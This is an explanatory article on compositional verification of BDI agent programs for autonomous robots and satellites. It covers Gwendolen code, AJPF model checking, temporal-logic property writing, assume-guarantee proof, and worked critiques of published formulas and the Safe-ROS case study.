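# Compositional verification of agent programs: combining agent model checking with temporal and modal proof

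## What is verified, and why it is done in parts

Compositional verification of agent programs examines the parts of an autonomous system separately to prove that the whole system behaves as its designers require. These systems are robots, satellites, road vehicles and unmanned aircraft that work for long stretches without a human operator. A tool called a model checker goes through every possible execution of the program that makes the system's decisions, to establish how the program responds to whatever inputs it receives. A logical proof then combines this result with stated assumptions about everything else, such as sensors, motors, radio links and other machines. The fullest account of the method comes from researchers at Liverpool, Sheffield and Southampton. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) applies it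 to a search-and-rescue robot, satellites and a car's cruise control.

### A decision-maker above a control system

Most machines of this kind contain feedback controllers, which measure a quantity such as position or speed, compare it with the desired value and adjust the motors accordingly. A feedback controller can hold a satellite on its path, but it is poorly suited to handling a burst fuel line, when the satellite must switch valves, abandon its path and work out a new one. Designers therefore often put a separate decision-making program, the agent, above the control system.

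The satellite design of Dennis and colleagues shows the layers clearly. The physical world is at the bottom, and feedback controllers above it steer the spacecraft in real time. The next layer, the abstraction engine, turns the stream of numbers from the sensors into discrete statements called percepts. For example, a thruster fuel pressure reading of 65.3 can become the percept "a thruster is broken". The agent, at the top, reads the percepts and chooses what to do. The abstraction engine then converts the agent's command into instructions for the controllers. A further component does numerical work on request, such as calculating a new controller.

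The agent at the top of this stack can be checked exhaustively because it has so few cases to distinguish. Dennis points out in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that the agent rarely bases a choice on the exact value of a sensor. It relies on other components to report, usually as a yes or no, that a value has crossed a threshold. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) divide the work in the same way for robots in nuclear stores in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. An agent written as explicit rules makes the executive decisions, and machine learning is used for narrower jobs such as classifying images.

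### Beliefs, goals and plans

Programmers usually write such agents using the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are the information the program has stored about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Plans specify how it acts given its beliefs and goals. These psychological terms refer to data structures. For example, "the agent believes there is an obstacle" means that the program can derive `obstacle` from its stored information.

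Gwendolen is a BDI programming language whose designers intended it for verification. The example that will recur in later sections is a small Gwendolen program for a robot searching collapsed buildings after an earthquake. The area is a grid of 3 by 3 squares with at most one trapped human on it, and the robot's sensor is supposed to detect the human only when both are in the same square. The robot starts with the goal `leave`, and keeps trying to achieve that goal until it acquires the belief `leave`. A Gwendolen plan has the form `trigger : { guard } <- body;`. The trigger is an event, the guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body is a list of steps. Three plans from the preprint version of the study, which first circulated in 2013 (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, is the current copy),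 run as follows:

```
+!leave : { ~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y) } <-
    +at(X,Y),
    move_to(X,Y);

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty,
            B unchecked(X1,Y1) } <-
    +empty(X,Y),
    -at(X,Y),
    +at(X1,Y1),
    move_to(X1,Y1);

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } <- +found;
```

The trigger `+!leave` means the agent has the goal `leave`. In the guards, `B` stands for "believes", `~` for "not" and a comma for "and". Other capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in from the stored beliefs. In the bodies, `+` adds a belief and `-` deletes one, while `move_to` is an action the agent sends to the motors.

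The first plan applies when the robot has no belief about where it is. The robot picks an unchecked square, records that it is there, and moves. The longer plan applies when the robot has reached a square and has no belief that a human is in it. The robot records the square as empty, deletes its old position, records a new one, and moves on. The last plan adds the belief `found` when the robot believes that a human is in its square. Adding `found` triggers another plan, which messages a second robot that can lift rubble.

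Two reasoning rules define the remaining terms. A square is `unchecked` if the robot is not there and has no belief that the square is empty or holds a human. The agent derives `area_empty` when it believes that every square on the grid is empty. Both rules treat a belief that is not stored as one the agent does not hold, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

In the plan bodies, the program adds `at(X1,Y1)` before it calls `move_to(X1,Y1)`, so for a while the belief store places the robot in a square it has not reached. If the wheels jam, that belief stays in the store. Dennis and colleagues chose this order to keep the example small, and warn that it would be dangerous in a real robot.

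### Runs, model checking and proof

A run is one complete sequence of states of the system, possibly infinite. Linear temporal logic describes single runs. The formula □p means that p holds at every moment from now on, and ◇p means that p holds at some moment, now or later. The operators combine: □(p ⇒ ◇q) means that whenever p holds, q holds then or afterwards. A property one would want of the rescue robot, with the subscript s for the searching robot, is

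□(B<sub>s</sub> leave ⇒ (B<sub>s</sub> found ∨ B<sub>s</sub> area_empty)),

which requires that the robot never believes it can leave unless it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. Properties that forbid something at every moment are safety properties. Properties that require something to happen eventually are liveness properties.

A model checker decides whether a formula of this kind holds on every run. Dennis gives the example of an agent with two plans: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four cases to explore. If the agent is required to try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, the property holds in three of the cases. In the case with both an obstacle and a path, the agent drives on if the path-following plan has priority. According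 to Dennis, the method typically finds errors like this, where several events coincide and the programmer has not specified the behaviour properly.

In ordinary model checking, an engineer writes a simplified model of the software and a tool explores that model, so somebody must still argue that the software matches it. Program model checking avoids this step by exploring the executions of the program itself. Java PathFinder does this for Java with a modified virtual machine that can return to earlier points in an execution and try the alternatives. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) extends it to agent languages whose interpreters run in Java, such as Gwendolen. Luckcuck and colleagues stress that AJPF checks the code the agent will later run, and does so before deployment, so the check doesn't affect the agent's performance. The check is slow, because a real program contains more instructions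 than a model of it, and lower-level ones. The agent's environment is still modelled, since its percepts come from Java code that stands in for the sensors, the controllers and the world.

Deductive proof starts from a logical description of a system and derives the desired property by rules of inference, without enumerating states. It can cover infinitely many cases at once, though it often takes skilled labour. Its main use here is to combine results that other tools have established.

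The combination follows a style of reasoning that Jayadev Misra, Mani Chandy and Cliff Jones developed in the early 1980s under the names assume-guarantee and rely-guarantee. Its unit is the triple ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩: if component M runs in surroundings that satisfy the assumption A, then the guarantee G holds. In its simplest form the rule for joining two components is

from ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩,

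where "true" is the assumption that demands nothing and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components running together. Let M₁ be the rescue agent, M₂ the sensor system, A the statement that the percept `human` arrives whenever a human is in the robot's square, and G some promise about what the agent then does. If someone proves that the sensor system delivers A, the promise holds of the pair. If nobody does, A remains an environment assumption and the promise is conditional on it.

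The rule is safe because the proof about M₂ does not depend on M₁. Dennis and colleagues caution that circular cases need more care. Suppose each of two robots is guaranteed to move eventually if the other eventually moves. Both can stand still forever without violating either guarantee.

### Why not one model of everything

The traditional alternative models decisions, control and physics in a single hybrid automaton. This is a state machine in which each state has its own equations for how continuous quantities such as speed change, and a condition that must hold for the system to stay in that state. When the condition fails, the automaton moves to another state, and further rules set the starting values there. A model checker for hybrid automata calculates the set of values the system can reach in each state.

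The calculation of reachable regions is hard to divide into parts, because the region reachable in one state depends on the values with which the system entered it, and those depend on the states before. An engineer who changes one decision rule may therefore have to recheck the whole automaton. Complex decisions also make the automaton larger. Linear hybrid automata, the class that tools most often handle, allow only conjunctions of linear inequalities as conditions, so a single logical inference can become a chain of states with the same physics. Dennis and colleagues cite two earlier works, one of them their own, as evidence that hybrid automata scale poorly as decisions grow more complex. Engineers often respond by replacing the decision-making with a free choice among all its possible outcomes. This keeps the model small, but the checker may then report dangers that the real decision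 program would have ruled out.

Hybrid automata remain useful despite these difficulties, and work on them has also become compositional. The model checker PHAVer can replace one subsystem with an abstraction while it checks another. The theorem prover KeYmaera handles richer conditions than linear automata allow, but its low-level language makes complex decision-making cumbersome to write. Dennis and colleagues call their own approach complementary to this work because it abstracts from the physics to examine the decisions, while hybrid methods do the reverse. Hybrid methods are therefore more important for a system whose danger lies mostly in its physical behaviour, such as its braking curve.

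Their other objection, which would stand even if the scaling problem disappeared, is that a large executable model can hide its assumptions. Any model of the real world contains guesses about how the world behaves, and when these are deep in the code, users and even the modellers may overlook them. For example, a proof that the robot avoids collisions may depend on a line of code that assumes no obstacle ever moves. Readers can challenge the same guess more easily if it is written out as a premise of a logical proof.

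### From facts to beliefs

Checking the agent without a model of the world requires properties that concern only the agent. The usual safety property, □¬bad, means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens".

The two do not match. □B¬bad requires that at every moment the agent believes that nothing bad is the case. The gloss corresponds to □¬B bad, which requires only that the agent at no moment believes something bad is the case. They come apart when the agent has no opinion:

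| What the agent believes at a given moment | B¬bad | ¬B bad |
|---|---|---|
| that something bad is the case | false | false |
| that nothing bad is the case | true | true |
| neither | false | true |
| both (inconsistent beliefs) | true | false |

The formula is thus the stronger requirement for an agent with consistent beliefs. AJPF can check only the gloss directly, because its belief operator applies to simple statements and not to negated ones. An engineer who wants the stronger requirement can give the agent a positive belief such as `safe` and check □B safe.

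A property of the agent's beliefs does not by itself support any conclusion about the world. A robot with a dead obstacle sensor can satisfy □¬B bad while it drives into walls, and a false alarm violates the same formula when no harm has occurred. Deriving □¬bad from □¬B bad requires the extra premise □(bad ⇒ B bad), meaning that the agent notices every bad event. Deriving it from □B¬bad requires only □(B¬bad ⇒ ¬bad), meaning that the agent is never wrong when it believes that all is well. If the agent's beliefs are consistent, the first premise implies the second, so the printed formula, □B¬bad, requires more of the agent program and less of the sensors.

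Liveness properties change in the same way, from ◇good to ◇B good, and here the formula matches its gloss. The new property again does not guarantee that the good state occurs. For example, the rescue robot forms its `at` belief early, so it can come to believe `at(2,2)` without ever arriving.

The method distinguishes a bad choice from bad information. Dennis and colleagues consider showing that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe one of the most crucial parts of verification, much as one might judge human operators by what they knew. The formula □¬B bad does not strictly express this requirement. If the sensors can report `bad`, no agent program can prevent the report from arriving, and the formula fails as soon as the modelled environment supplies it. Checkable properties therefore tend to be conditional, like Dennis's requirement that an agent try to stop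 if it believes there is an obstacle.

### The five steps

In plain words, the 2013 method runs as follows.

1. Write the agent program, or a model of it, and describe its interface: every input it can receive and every output it can produce.
2. Model-check the agent in a deliberately crude version of its surroundings, built from the list of inputs. The result is some property φ of the agent.
3. Where assumptions about the environment are available, write them as logical statements and derive further properties from them together with φ.
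4. When the agent changes, return to step 1. When knowledge of the environment improves, revise step 3.
5. For a system of several agents, model-check each one separately and combine the results by deduction.

The crude surroundings in step 2 are an over-approximation, meaning they allow every behaviour of the real surroundings and possibly more. If φ holds on all runs there, it also holds on the real runs, provided that the list of inputs is complete. A failure is less informative, since it may come from a combination of inputs that never occurs in practice. The division into parts saves work in step 4. Better data on a sensor's reliability changes a premise of the proof but doesn't affect the model-checking result. A new sensor that delivers a new percept changes the interface, so the engineer has to start again from the beginning.

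### The approach in current use

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the agent part of this method to a four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard, unverified packages from the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting robot software. A separate Gwendolen agent monitors the robot. The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. A small Java component acts as an abstraction engine. It takes the smallest distance in each laser scan and gives the agent the percept `too_close` if that distance is below 0.05 metres. The agent's only plan is to perform the action `stop_moving` when it receives `too_close`, and then add the belief `stopped`.

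The researchers used AJPF to verify □(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped). They then modelled the software node that passes speed commands to the wheels and replaces them with zero when the agent calls for a stop. The running node is written in Python, but they wrote the model in the verification language Dafny, which proved automatically that the model forwards or blocks commands as intended. The agent repeatedly stopped the robot in simulation, and the robot stopped in every case in a laboratory where the team moved obstacles by hand.

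The tests are better evidence of stopping than the AJPF result. The plan adds `stopped` straight after issuing the command, so the belief means only that the agent gave the command, whether or not the wheels have stopped. The formula also replaces "immediately" with "eventually", because AJPF cannot express explicit time limits. In the published listing, the verification environment supplies `stopped` at random and never supplies `too_close`. Unless other code in the project supplies `too_close`, the agent never believes it during the check, and the formula holds without the plan ever running.

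Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that they have no compositional guarantee for the whole system. The AJPF result and the Dafny proof are separate, and no argument yet combines them to show that the robot halts before it touches anything. Such an argument would need premises about the laser's accuracy, the delivery of the stop message and the distance the robot covers while braking.

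## Listing the agent's inputs and stating its properties

Before running a model checker, an engineer has to list every input the agent can receive and write the properties it should have as formulas. Mistakes in either are hard to notice afterwards, because the tool explores only the listed inputs and checks each formula as typed, whether or not it expresses the requirement.

### Reading the inputs off the code

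In Dennis and colleagues' design, the abstraction engine and the agent share a set of beliefs, Σ, and sensor data reaches the agent only through this set. The abstraction engine's code marks each addition to the set with `+Σ` and each removal with `-Σ`, so an engineer can find the agent's percepts by searching for these two symbols.

The cruise control for a single lane is the smallest example. Its abstraction engine adds and removes four percepts: `safe` (the car is a safe distance behind the one in front), `at_speed_limit`, `driver_accelerates` and `driver_brakes`. None has parameters, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The list includes those in which the driver presses both pedals at once, since a faulty sensor could report that.

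The satellite takes more work because its percepts have parameters, and the engineer must fix the values each can take.

| Percept | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| `close_to(Pos)` | the satellite is close to position Pos | none, left, middle, right, or one of the four corners of a square |
| `broken(X)` | thruster X is broken | x, y or z |
| `thruster_bank_line(X,B,L)` | thruster X is in bank B and uses fuel line L | X as above; B and L are 1 or 2 |
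| `get_close_to(Pos,P)` | P is a plan for reaching Pos | Pos as above; P is always `plan` |

The search has to cover the whole abstraction engine, including the code that carries out the agent's commands. For example, the engine adds `get_close_to` when the numerical component returns a plan the agent asked for, and it changes `thruster_bank_line` when it switches the valves at the agent's command.

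Dennis and colleagues took the thruster names from the physical satellite and the positions from the formations they were considering. Plan names have no fixed range, because the numerical component generates them as it runs. The agent's code passes on a plan's name without examining it, so a single placeholder, `plan`, can stand for all of them. However, the agent's command is then `execute(plan)` whatever position the plan leads to, so if a fault made the satellite execute an old plan for the wrong position, the check could not distinguish that command from a correct one.

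With all the parameters filled in, the table yields 8 + 3 + 12 + 8 = 31 percepts, which can combine in about 2.1 billion ways. Dennis and colleagues therefore supplied only a few values in each check and published tables of the ones they used. In the simplest check the environment could supply only `close_to(middle)` and `get_close_to(middle, plan)`, so the result covers only a satellite heading for the middle position with thrusters that never fail.

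The agent that leads the satellite formation controls no hardware and has no abstraction engine, so all its inputs are messages. Dennis and colleagues found them by reading the other agents' code to see what messages it sends. The leader can receive `maintaining(AgName)`, which a satellite sends to report that it is holding its position, and `aborted(thruster_failure, AgName)`. A satellite can receive `assuming_formation(F)`, `position(Pos)` and `drop_formation(F)`. There are four satellite names and two formations, a line and a square.

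### Gaps in the list

A list drawn from the code of known agents covers only the messages those agents send. An unknown agent could send something else, and a transmission fault could produce a message that appears in no agent's code. Dennis and colleagues state that their analysis excludes both cases, as well as malicious agents that send conflicting messages. An engineer worried about corruption can add the corrupted forms to the list, but this increases the number of combinations.

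Inputs can also be missing by oversight because Dennis and colleagues selected them by hand, and they would like to automate the selection for this reason. Their printed code contains some mismatches. When a satellite aborts, the leader sends `new_instruction(drop_formation(F))`, which is not on the list of messages, while the satellite's plan waits for `new_instructions`, in the plural. The leader also has plans for answering a request called `send_position(Ag)`, which is not listed either. These mismatches may not affect the results, since the printed code is a simplified version and the multi-agent checks leave out thruster failure. Even so, a useful cross-check would be to go through the receiving agent's triggers and guards and account for every belief or goal that the agent tests but never creates itself.

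A faulty plan can pass the check if the percept it responds to is missing from the inputs, because the plan never runs, as with `too_close` in the Safe-ROS listing.

### The property language

AJPF accepts formulas of the following form, where `ag` is the name of an agent and `f` is a simple statement without variables, such as `at(0,2)`:

```
φ ::= B(ag, f) | G(ag, f) | I(ag, f) | A(ag, f) | P(f)
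    | φ ∨ φ | ¬φ | φ U φ | φ R φ
```

U stands for "until", and p U q means that q holds at some moment and p holds at every moment before it. R stands for "release", the counterpart of "until" from which "always" is usually derived. The other operators are abbreviations. For example, ◇p stands for true U p, □p for ¬◇¬p, and p ⇒ q for ¬p ∨ q. "For every square" is shorthand for a conjunction with one part per square, so it has nine parts on the rescue robot's grid.

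The language has no operator for "at the next moment". In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain that they left it out partly because it is unclear what counts as the next step of a BDI program. An engineer also cannot nest the agent operators, for instance to state that one agent believes that another believes something.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, define the five agent operators by the data that each one reads:

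| Operator | True when | Where AJPF looks |
|---|---|---|
| B(ag, f), belief | the agent can derive f | stored beliefs and reasoning rules |
| G(ag, f), goal | f is one of the agent's goals | commitments to goals recorded in its intentions, since there is no separate list of goals |
| I(ag, f), intention | f is a goal and the agent has selected a plan for it | the same intentions, with a plan attached |
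| A(ag, f), action | the last action that changed the environment was f, performed by ag | the most recent action |
| P(f), percept | f holds in the environment | the Java code that models the environment |

P therefore describes the modelled environment. If that environment supplies percepts at random, P(obstacle) means only that the environment is currently supplying `obstacle`, which the agent may not have taken in yet.

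AJPF normally evaluates these tests at the end of a reasoning cycle, in which the interpreter takes in percepts, chooses a plan and carries out part of it. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues report in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs* that this greatly reduces the number of states, but they warn that properties must not depend on changes within a cycle. For example, if the program adds the belief `bad` and deletes it before the cycle ends, the formula □¬B bad still holds.

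### Belief as a query

The belief operator works like a condition in a plan's guard. To evaluate B(ag, f), AJPF calls the inference procedure of the agent's own language, which checks whether f can be derived from the stored beliefs and the program's rules. For example, B area_empty can be true even though the rescue robot never stores `area_empty`.

The earlier definition by Bordini and colleagues counted only stored statements as beliefs. Under that definition, a robot that correctly left an empty area would violate the requirement □(B leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty)), because neither `found` nor `area_empty` would be in its belief store. Languages can also replace the inference procedure with their own, so the meaning of B depends on the interpreter as well as the formula.

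Under negation as failure, ¬B f is true when the query for f fails. It can therefore be true both of an agent that has evidence against f and of one that has no information about f, so "does not believe f" is weaker than "believes not f".

The rescue robot's program records a square as empty merely because it has no belief that a human is there. If the sensor is dead, the query for `human` fails in every square, so the robot records all nine squares as empty, derives `area_empty` and leaves. The requirement about leaving still holds, even if someone is under the rubble.

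A wrong name in a formula also makes a query fail. The published version of the leaving requirement uses the belief `can_leave`, but the printed part of the program adds `leave`. If nothing in the program creates `can_leave`, B can_leave is false in every state and the formula holds for any robot.

Treating belief as a query also means that the usual axioms of a logic of belief aren't guaranteed to hold, so a later proof that uses them has to justify them.

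### Truth on a run and truth of a program

Dennis and colleagues intend to use standard linear temporal logic, but their published definitions of the temporal operators, taken literally, conflict with it. They define φ U ψ as true at a state of the program if, in all runs of the program, ψ eventually holds and φ holds until then. They define ¬φ as true whenever φ is not. Together, these clauses make ¬◇p true if at least one run avoids p, when it should require every run to avoid p. A safety property such as □¬bad, which abbreviates ¬◇bad, would then be true of a program if a single run avoided the bad event.

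The problem also affects implications. For example, a faulty rescue robot might see a human but never form the belief `found`, and its model might have just two runs.

| Run | ◇B human | ◇B found | ◇B human ⇒ ◇B found |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sensor reports a human | true | false | false |
| the sensor never reports a human | false | false | true |

In standard linear temporal logic the formula must hold on every run, so the first run exposes the fault. Under the published definitions, each ◇ is evaluated over all runs before the implication combines the results. The second run makes "on all runs the robot eventually sees a human" false, so the implication is true and the faulty robot passes.

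The standard definition evaluates a whole formula on one run σ, starting from a moment i, and mentions all runs only at the end:

- σ, i ⊨ ¬φ if and only if σ, i ⊨ φ does not hold.
- σ, i ⊨ φ U ψ if and only if there is a moment j ≥ i with σ, j ⊨ ψ, and σ, k ⊨ φ for every k from i up to but not including j.
- The program P satisfies φ if and only if σ, 0 ⊨ φ for every run σ of P.

A program can therefore satisfy neither φ nor ¬φ, as the two runs in the table show for ◇B human. Bordini and colleagues had defined "until" over the whole program. That is correct when "until" is the outermost operator, but it gives no rule for an "until" inside a negation or an implication. The published definition of R also mistakenly swaps the roles of the two formulas, so □p, the usual abbreviation of false R p, could never be true.

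The later proof that the rescue robot finds the human needs the standard reading. On any single run, the robot either believes at some moment that it sees the human, or it never does. In the second case, the proof uses the model-checking result to conclude that the robot visits every square *on that same run*. This step would not follow from a result that only established that if one property holds on all runs, then another holds on all runs.

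AJPF's implementation does work run by run. Bordini and colleagues describe how it negates the property and translates the result into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite run and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states again and again. The automaton then runs alongside the program. For the leaving requirement, the negated property is

◇(B leave ∧ ¬B found ∧ ¬B area_empty).

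An automaton for this formula needs only two states. It waits in the first until the program reaches a state where the robot believes `leave` and neither of the others. It can then move to the second state, which is marked, and stay there forever. A run that allows this move violates the requirement, and AJPF reports it. If the search is complete and finds no such run, the requirement holds on every run.

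Dennis, Fisher and Webster explain that AJPF handles the agent operators by listing the tests that occur in the property, such as B leave, and recording whether each is true or false in every program state. The temporal algorithm then works on a graph of numbered states with these labels. They caution that AJPF's own temporal algorithm offers much weaker assurance of correctness than long-established tools such as the model checker Spin, although they have tested it against well-known pitfalls. Exporting the graph to Spin is one way to check an important property independently.

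### Three requirements as formulas

*The car changes lane to the right only if it believes this is safe.* Dennis and colleagues write this as

□(A(car, change_right) ⇒ B(car, safe_right)).

If the arrow were reversed, the formula would require the car to change lane whenever it could do so safely. The formula as written is slightly stronger than the English, because A(car, change_right) stays true until another action replaces it, and the belief `safe_right` must last that long too. A check may therefore fail simply because the gap closed after the car had moved across.

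The action operator can have the opposite effect when it appears to the right of an implication arrow. One sample property in the 2011 account by Dennis and colleagues, □(G(ag2, g) ⇒ ◇A(ag2, g)), requires an agent with the goal g to eventually perform the action g. But if the agent performed g before acquiring the goal and has taken no other action since, the formula is satisfied without any new action.

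*If the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square.* The formula is

(□¬B human) ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)).

Dennis and colleagues use this version in their proof, but they print the "actual property checked" with the bracket in a different place:

□(¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2))).

This formula resembles the earlier requirement but applies again at every moment when the robot does not believe it sees a human. From each such moment the robot must go on to visit all nine squares, so it would have to search an empty grid endlessly. The printed program stops once it believes the area is empty, so it cannot satisfy this formula. The bracket is probably a misprint, and an engineer who typed the formula this way would get a false alarm.

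*The leader never believes it has assigned a satellite to two positions at the same time.* Here the printed formula is

□B position(ag1, left) ⇒ ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right)).

It errs in the more dangerous direction, because a faulty leader can satisfy it. The "and" on the right forbids only a triple assignment, so a leader that placed `ag1` both on the left and in the middle would pass. The missing outer bracket weakens the formula further. If □ applies only to the first belief, as it does in the correct search formula, the condition is that the leader believes `ag1` is on the left at every moment from the start. A leader that begins with no assignments never meets this condition, and the formula is trivially true. The requirement needs

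□(B position(ag1, left) ⇒ ¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∨ B position(ag1, right)))

together with □¬(B position(ag1, middle) ∧ B position(ag1, right)) for the remaining pair.

An engineer can catch such errors before using the tool by inventing a run that breaks the requirement and evaluating the formula on it by hand. In this case, the leader could believe throughout the run that `ag1` is both on the left and in the middle. The printed formula is true of that run, and the corrected one is false.

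## Model checking one agent against all listed inputs

Once an engineer has listed the agent's inputs and written its properties as formulas, AJPF can search for a run that violates one of those formulas. The search is easiest to follow on an agent small enough to check by hand.

### A check done by hand

The stop-or-follow-path agent from Dennis has one plan for each of its two percepts, `obstacle` and `path`. Suppose that in each reasoning cycle the agent reads its percepts, picks the first plan that applies and carries out that plan's action.

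| Percepts | Action if the stop plan comes first | Action if the path plan comes first |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | none |
| `obstacle` | stop | stop |
| `path` | follow | follow |
| both | stop | follow |

The requirement is that an agent that believes there is an obstacle will try to stop:

□(B obstacle ⇒ ◇A stop).

A single decision has only the four cases in the table. If the percepts can change before every cycle, there are infinitely many runs, but they all pass through the same six states. A state consists of the percepts the agent currently believes and the last action it took. When there are no percepts, the last action may be `stop`, `follow` or nothing yet, which gives three states. Each of the other three rows determines the action, so each adds one state. Every state has four successors, one for each combination of percepts.

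AJPF looks for violations, so it works with the negated formula,

◇(B obstacle ∧ □¬A stop).

This is true of a run if at some moment the agent believes there is an obstacle, and from then on its last action is never `stop`. A two-state Büchi automaton recognises such runs. It starts in a waiting state. When the agent believes `obstacle` and its last action is not `stop`, the automaton may move to its second state, which is marked. It can stay there only while the last action is not `stop`.

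The product of the program and the automaton contains every pair of states that can occur together. If the path plan comes first, all six program states can occur with the waiting state. Three can occur with the marked state: those in which the agent has just followed the path or followed it before its percepts disappeared. The product therefore has nine states. Because there are finitely many states, a violating run must keep returning to some marked state, so the search looks for a loop that contains one. Here it finds a short loop in which both percepts arrive, the agent follows the path, and both percepts arrive again. AJPF reports this run as a counterexample, which shows the programmer that the plans are in the wrong order.

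With the stop plan first, the agent's last action is `stop` whenever it believes `obstacle`. The automaton never leaves its waiting state, the product has six states, and the requirement holds.

The faulty agent could also keep driving for a hundred cycles with both percepts present and then stop when `path` disappears. That run satisfies the formula because ◇ sets no deadline. AJPF detects the fault only because the modelled environment can supply both percepts forever.

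### How AJPF runs the search

AJPF has to produce the six states itself by running the program. A translator first turns the agent program into Java data structures from the Agent Infrastructure Layer, a library for building interpreters for BDI languages. A controller object then combines these structures with the environment and the property's automaton, and Java PathFinder runs the controller on its own virtual machine. Dennis and colleagues (2011) describe how the controller has the agent complete one reasoning cycle, checks the property, advances the automaton and starts the next cycle.

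The branching comes from the environment, a Java class that chooses percepts by calling a random number generator. In an ordinary execution the call returns one value, but Java PathFinder backtracks to the call until it has tried every possible value. With k percepts, there are 2ᵏ possible outcomes each time the environment chooses. Dennis calls this kind of environment unstructured because it includes no assumptions about which percepts occur together or in what order.

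The search would never finish without some way to recognise repeated states. Java PathFinder computes a hash, a short number derived from the contents of the program's memory, and compares it with the hashes of earlier states. If it finds a match, it abandons the current path and goes back to the latest choice with untried values. Eight percepts give 256 combinations, so three successive choices allow almost 17 million sequences. With state matching, the largest check of a single satellite produced only 16,609 states.

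Matching works only if states that are equivalent for the agent also look the same in memory. A counter that goes up in every cycle would make every state new, so the designers tag such fields for Java PathFinder to ignore. They also mark some code, such as agent initialisation, as atomic, so the search does not branch inside it. Anyone who writes a new environment class has to take the same care, since an untagged counter can make a check that should take a few minutes run forever.

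AJPF runs on two virtual machines, because Java PathFinder's machine is itself a Java program running on an ordinary one. The agent program runs on Java PathFinder's machine, while the temporal algorithm and its labelled graph of states, known as a Kripke structure, are on the ordinary one. Dennis and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement in their work on exporting models: the ordinary machine is much faster, and the algorithm sometimes has to visit the states of a loop more than once.

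### Why a result for random percepts applies to real ones

Let P be the agent program, E the modelled environment and W the real one. Suppose that every run of P in W is also a run of P in E, and that AJPF has shown that φ holds of P in E. Then φ holds of P in W:

1. Take any run σ of P in W.
2. By the first supposition, σ is also a run of P in E.
3. Since φ holds on every run of P in E, it holds on σ.
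4. Since σ could be any run of P in W, φ holds on all of them.

The first supposition is true if E can always supply every set of percepts that W could supply at the same point. One can then reproduce any real run in E, because at each step E can supply the percepts that W supplied, and the agent, being the same program, can respond as it did before.

The argument works only for a formula that is true or false of each run separately. It would fail for the claim that the rescue robot finds the human on *some* run, because E might allow that run when W does not.

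"The same program" includes the interpreter. The interpreters built on the Agent Infrastructure Layer are separate from the ones programmers normally use for languages such as GOAL, another BDI language, though in theory both follow the same rules. The 2011 account leaves open whether its version of GOAL is equivalent to the published definition, but Dennis and colleagues think a proof would be feasible. An engineer who checks a program with one interpreter and deploys it with another needs an argument that the two behave alike.

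A deployed agent may go through thousands of cycles in which nothing changes. AJPF's property language has no "next" operator, so repeating a state a finite number of times doesn't change whether a formula is true of a run. Each real run therefore only has to match a modelled run apart from such repetitions.

### Runs that the published environment leaves out

For the rescue robot, the environment chooses new percepts whenever the agent requests them. Dennis and colleagues use a more restrictive environment for the satellite. To limit the search, they assume that actions take time but reasoning does not. Percepts and messages therefore change only when the agent acts, and requesting a calculation from the numerical component counts as an action.

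This rule excludes some real runs, but often harmlessly. Suppose the satellite asks for a plan and waits. The environment must supply the plan immediately or not at all, because a waiting agent takes no action that would bring new percepts. If nothing else changes in the meantime, a prompt reply and a late one differ only in how many times the waiting state repeats, and no formula can distinguish the two runs.

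The rule matters when percepts change twice without an action in between. A stop-or-follow-path agent that receives no percepts has no plan to apply, so it takes no action and, under the rule, never receives a percept again. AJPF would therefore not check what happens when an obstacle appears after a period without percepts. This agent would respond correctly because it stores nothing about that period, but a program that adds or deletes beliefs while it waits might not. An engineer can include the missing runs by having the environment choose new percepts in every cycle, but this creates many more branches.

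Leaving percepts off the list of inputs, as Dennis and colleagues did to save time, narrows the result further. If the environment never supplies `broken(x)`, the proof above covers only real environments in which thruster x never reports a fault. This assumption limits the result just as one written into the formula would, but it appears only in the list of inputs, so anyone who reuses the result should keep the list with it.

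### The single-satellite study

The agent in this study controls one satellite in low Earth orbit, which must take the middle position in a line of satellites. The agent requests a plan to get there, executes it and waits until the satellite is close to the position. It then orders the control system to hold the position and adds the belief `maintaining(middle)`. If a thruster's first fuel line breaks, the agent can switch to the second.

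An unstructured environment can simply withhold the plan, so no agent program could guarantee arrival. Dennis and colleagues therefore write assumptions into the formula. The first two, for agent ag1, are

PlanningSucceeds: □(A query(get_close_to(middle, P)) ⇒ ◇B have_plan(middle, plan))

PlanExecutionSucceeds: □(A perf(execute(plan)) ⇒ ◇B in_position(middle))

and the property they check is

PlanningSucceeds ∧ PlanExecutionSucceeds ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle).

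AJPF still explores the runs on which the plan never arrives. PlanningSucceeds is false on those runs, so the implication is true and the runs are not violations. The automaton for the negated property accepts a run only if both assumptions hold on it and the agent never believes `maintaining(middle)`. Each added assumption therefore tends to enlarge the automaton but does not reduce the number of percept combinations.

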